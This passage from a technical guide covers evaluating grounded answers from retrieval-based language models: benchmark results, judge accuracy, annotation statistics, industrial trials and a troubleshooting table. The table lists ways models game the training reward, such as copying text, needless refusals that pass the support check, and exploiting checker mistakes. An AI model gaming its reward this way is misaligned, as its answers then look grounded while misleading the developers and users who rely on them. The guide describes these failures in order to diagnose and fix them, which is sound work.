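In the process Google DeepMind (2024) describes, judge models first reject responses that don't address the request, then check whether the source supports the rest. The final score averages their verdicts. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, the first step lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved the top model to second place. The judge models also scored their own responses 3.23% higher on average, so a builder should avoid using a model to judge itself.

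*The FACTS Leaderboard* gives December 2025 results for a second version of the grounding benchmark, with new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average across the four FACTS benchmarks but scored lower on grounding than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so moving to a newer model can make grounded answers worse. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%. Newer models may have passed it since.

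The judges are only moderately accurate. On 320 responses that people had labelled, the published rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses and GPT-5 accepted 22. A judge that accepted everything would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either model (76% and 72%), but it would have caught no errors. The benchmark also does not measure copying, so a pasted passage that meets the request can get full marks.

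### Why people have to compare whole answers

Scoring each sentence separately can't detect when an answer omits a crucial condition or when two accurate sentences are misleading together. A judge model can read the whole answer, but testers need to check its preferences against those of human reviewers. These reviewers need to read the retrieved passages too, because otherwise they rarely notice invented claims.

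Pham and colleagues had two graduate-level annotators do both kinds of check without knowing which model had written what. For the first, they took 250 ELI5 questions and picked one authored sentence at random from each of two answers, one written by Llama-3.1-8B before ASC and one after. The annotators found 83 of the 250 sentences (33.2%) unsupported before ASC and 62 (24.8%) after. If ASC had no effect, a difference this large would arise about one time in a hundred.

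That is a relative drop of 25%. For the same model and question set, the judge model's ratings showed a relative drop of 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. Some of the gap may be due to the two methods sampling sentences differently, but the human figure is safer to plan with.

For the second check, the annotators compared 150 pairs of whole answers, from all four models and all five sets of questions.

| ASC compared with | ASC preferred | Other preferred | Ties |
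|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 22 | 12 | 41 |
| The KL penalty | 28 | 14 | 33 |

A sign test shows how much these numbers establish. It leaves out the ties and treats each remaining pair as a coin toss, which is what it would be if people had no real preference. Against the starting model, 34 pairs had a winner. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12, in either direction, is

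$$p = 2\sum_{k=22}^{34}\binom{34}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{34} \approx 0.12$$

The same calculation for the comparison with the KL penalty, which had 28 wins out of 42, gives a p-value of about 0.04. Only this second result is significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. A careful analyst would halve the cut-off to 0.025 because there are two tests, and then neither result is significant.

So the annotators chose ASC more often, but this doesn't prove that people prefer it, and the result of the first comparison could easily be luck. If people really chose ASC in 65% of the pairs that had a winner, a builder would need about 90 such pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. If the same share of pairs tied as in the first comparison, the builder would have to show people about 200 pairs in total.

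The annotators judged more than half of the first set of pairs to be ties. They were also given the same instructions as the judge model, which were to ignore wording. A builder who began training because users found the answers stilted should therefore ask about that separately, for example with "Which of these would you rather get as a reply?"

### Tests with real customers

Real customers ask questions that no test set contains, but companies usually change several things before they run a trial. Ant Group, for example, ran a blind test of its insurance model, INS-S1, against a Qwen model with business fine-tuning. If the two models were compared directly, their shares of wins and ties imply that INS-S1 won 49.6% of the comparisons, lost 40.7% and tied the rest. The answers were almost the same length, so a preference for longer answers probably doesn't explain the lead.

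A lead of that size needs about 440 comparisons to be significant, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how many they ran. To find out whether the penalty on copying contributed to the lead, they would have had to compare INS-S1 with a version trained without the penalty.

In *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial of an assistant that answers advertisers' questions at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on a weighted sum of four rewards, for faithfulness, style, safety and valid web links, with double weight on the last two. They then split traffic evenly between the new system and an older one based on DeepSeek-V3 for two weeks.

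| Measure | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| Dislikes | 0.26% | 0.14% |
| Invented links | 0.0041% | 0.0003% |
| Time until the answer begins | 2.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

Users seem to have been happier with the new system, but fewer than one in 200 left any rating, and those who did may not be typical. Reliably detecting a rise in likes from 0.21% to 0.27% takes over 100,000 answers from each system. A company with less traffic would learn more from a few hundred careful comparisons.

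The trial can't show how much the rewards contributed, because the search step changed too. In a trial that Li and colleagues present as evidence for the new search step, likes rose by exactly the same amount, and dislikes fell to 0.18%. The new system also filters out invented links before users see them, so the filter, as well as the training, may have contributed to the drop in that row.

Their offline test separates the effects of the two changes better because both versions used the new search step. Experts found hallucinations in 14 of 3,000 answers (0.47%) from a version with ordinary fine-tuning and in 4 (0.13%) after GRPO. If no question led to hallucinations in both versions, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so GRPO probably did help. On questions from the FaithEval benchmark that the supplied text couldn't answer, accuracy rose from 44.6% for the original Qwen model to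 53.4%. The researchers didn't measure copying.

A builder can get clearer evidence by keeping the search step, prompt and filters the same for everyone and changing only the model. A test of whether a copy penalty helps should compare two models that differ only in that penalty.

### From symptom to cause

The table lists the problems these tests are most likely to reveal. Several of the changes worked in one or two experiments on small models, and others are only suggestions, so the builder should rerun the whole panel after trying any of them.

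| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Copy share rises with the reward | The checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones | Penalise only copying above a threshold, or give copied sentences no credit |
| Training swings between heavy copying and none | A linear copy penalty is close to the weight at which the ranking flips | Replace it with a threshold |
| Answers get shorter | Dropping a risky sentence raises the average | Credit each supported sentence separately, or strengthen the KL penalty |
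| Sentences repeat what the user said | The checker accepts them from the question alone | Give vacuous sentences no credit |
| The model declines questions that the passages answer | Refusals pass the support check | Give refusals no reward when the passages contain the answer |
| The model answers questions that the passages don't cover | Declining earns nothing | Train on unanswerable questions and reward justified refusals |
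| Answers are accurate but wander off the question | The reward counts supported claims, whatever they are about | Add a relevance test, or a judge's preference between whole answers |
| Languages mix, or the same sentence pattern keeps returning | The model has found a way around the overlap check | Penalise the new pattern, and read samples at every check |
| The reward rises but people find as many errors as before | The model exploits the checker's mistakes | Use a more accurate checker, or stop training earlier |
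| The panel looks fine but users call the answers stiff | Close paraphrase or laboured explanation, which copy share doesn't measure | Train on pairs in which people chose the more direct answer |
| Answers match the passages but are wrong | The search step returns old or irrelevant pages | Fix the index or the search, and leave the model alone |
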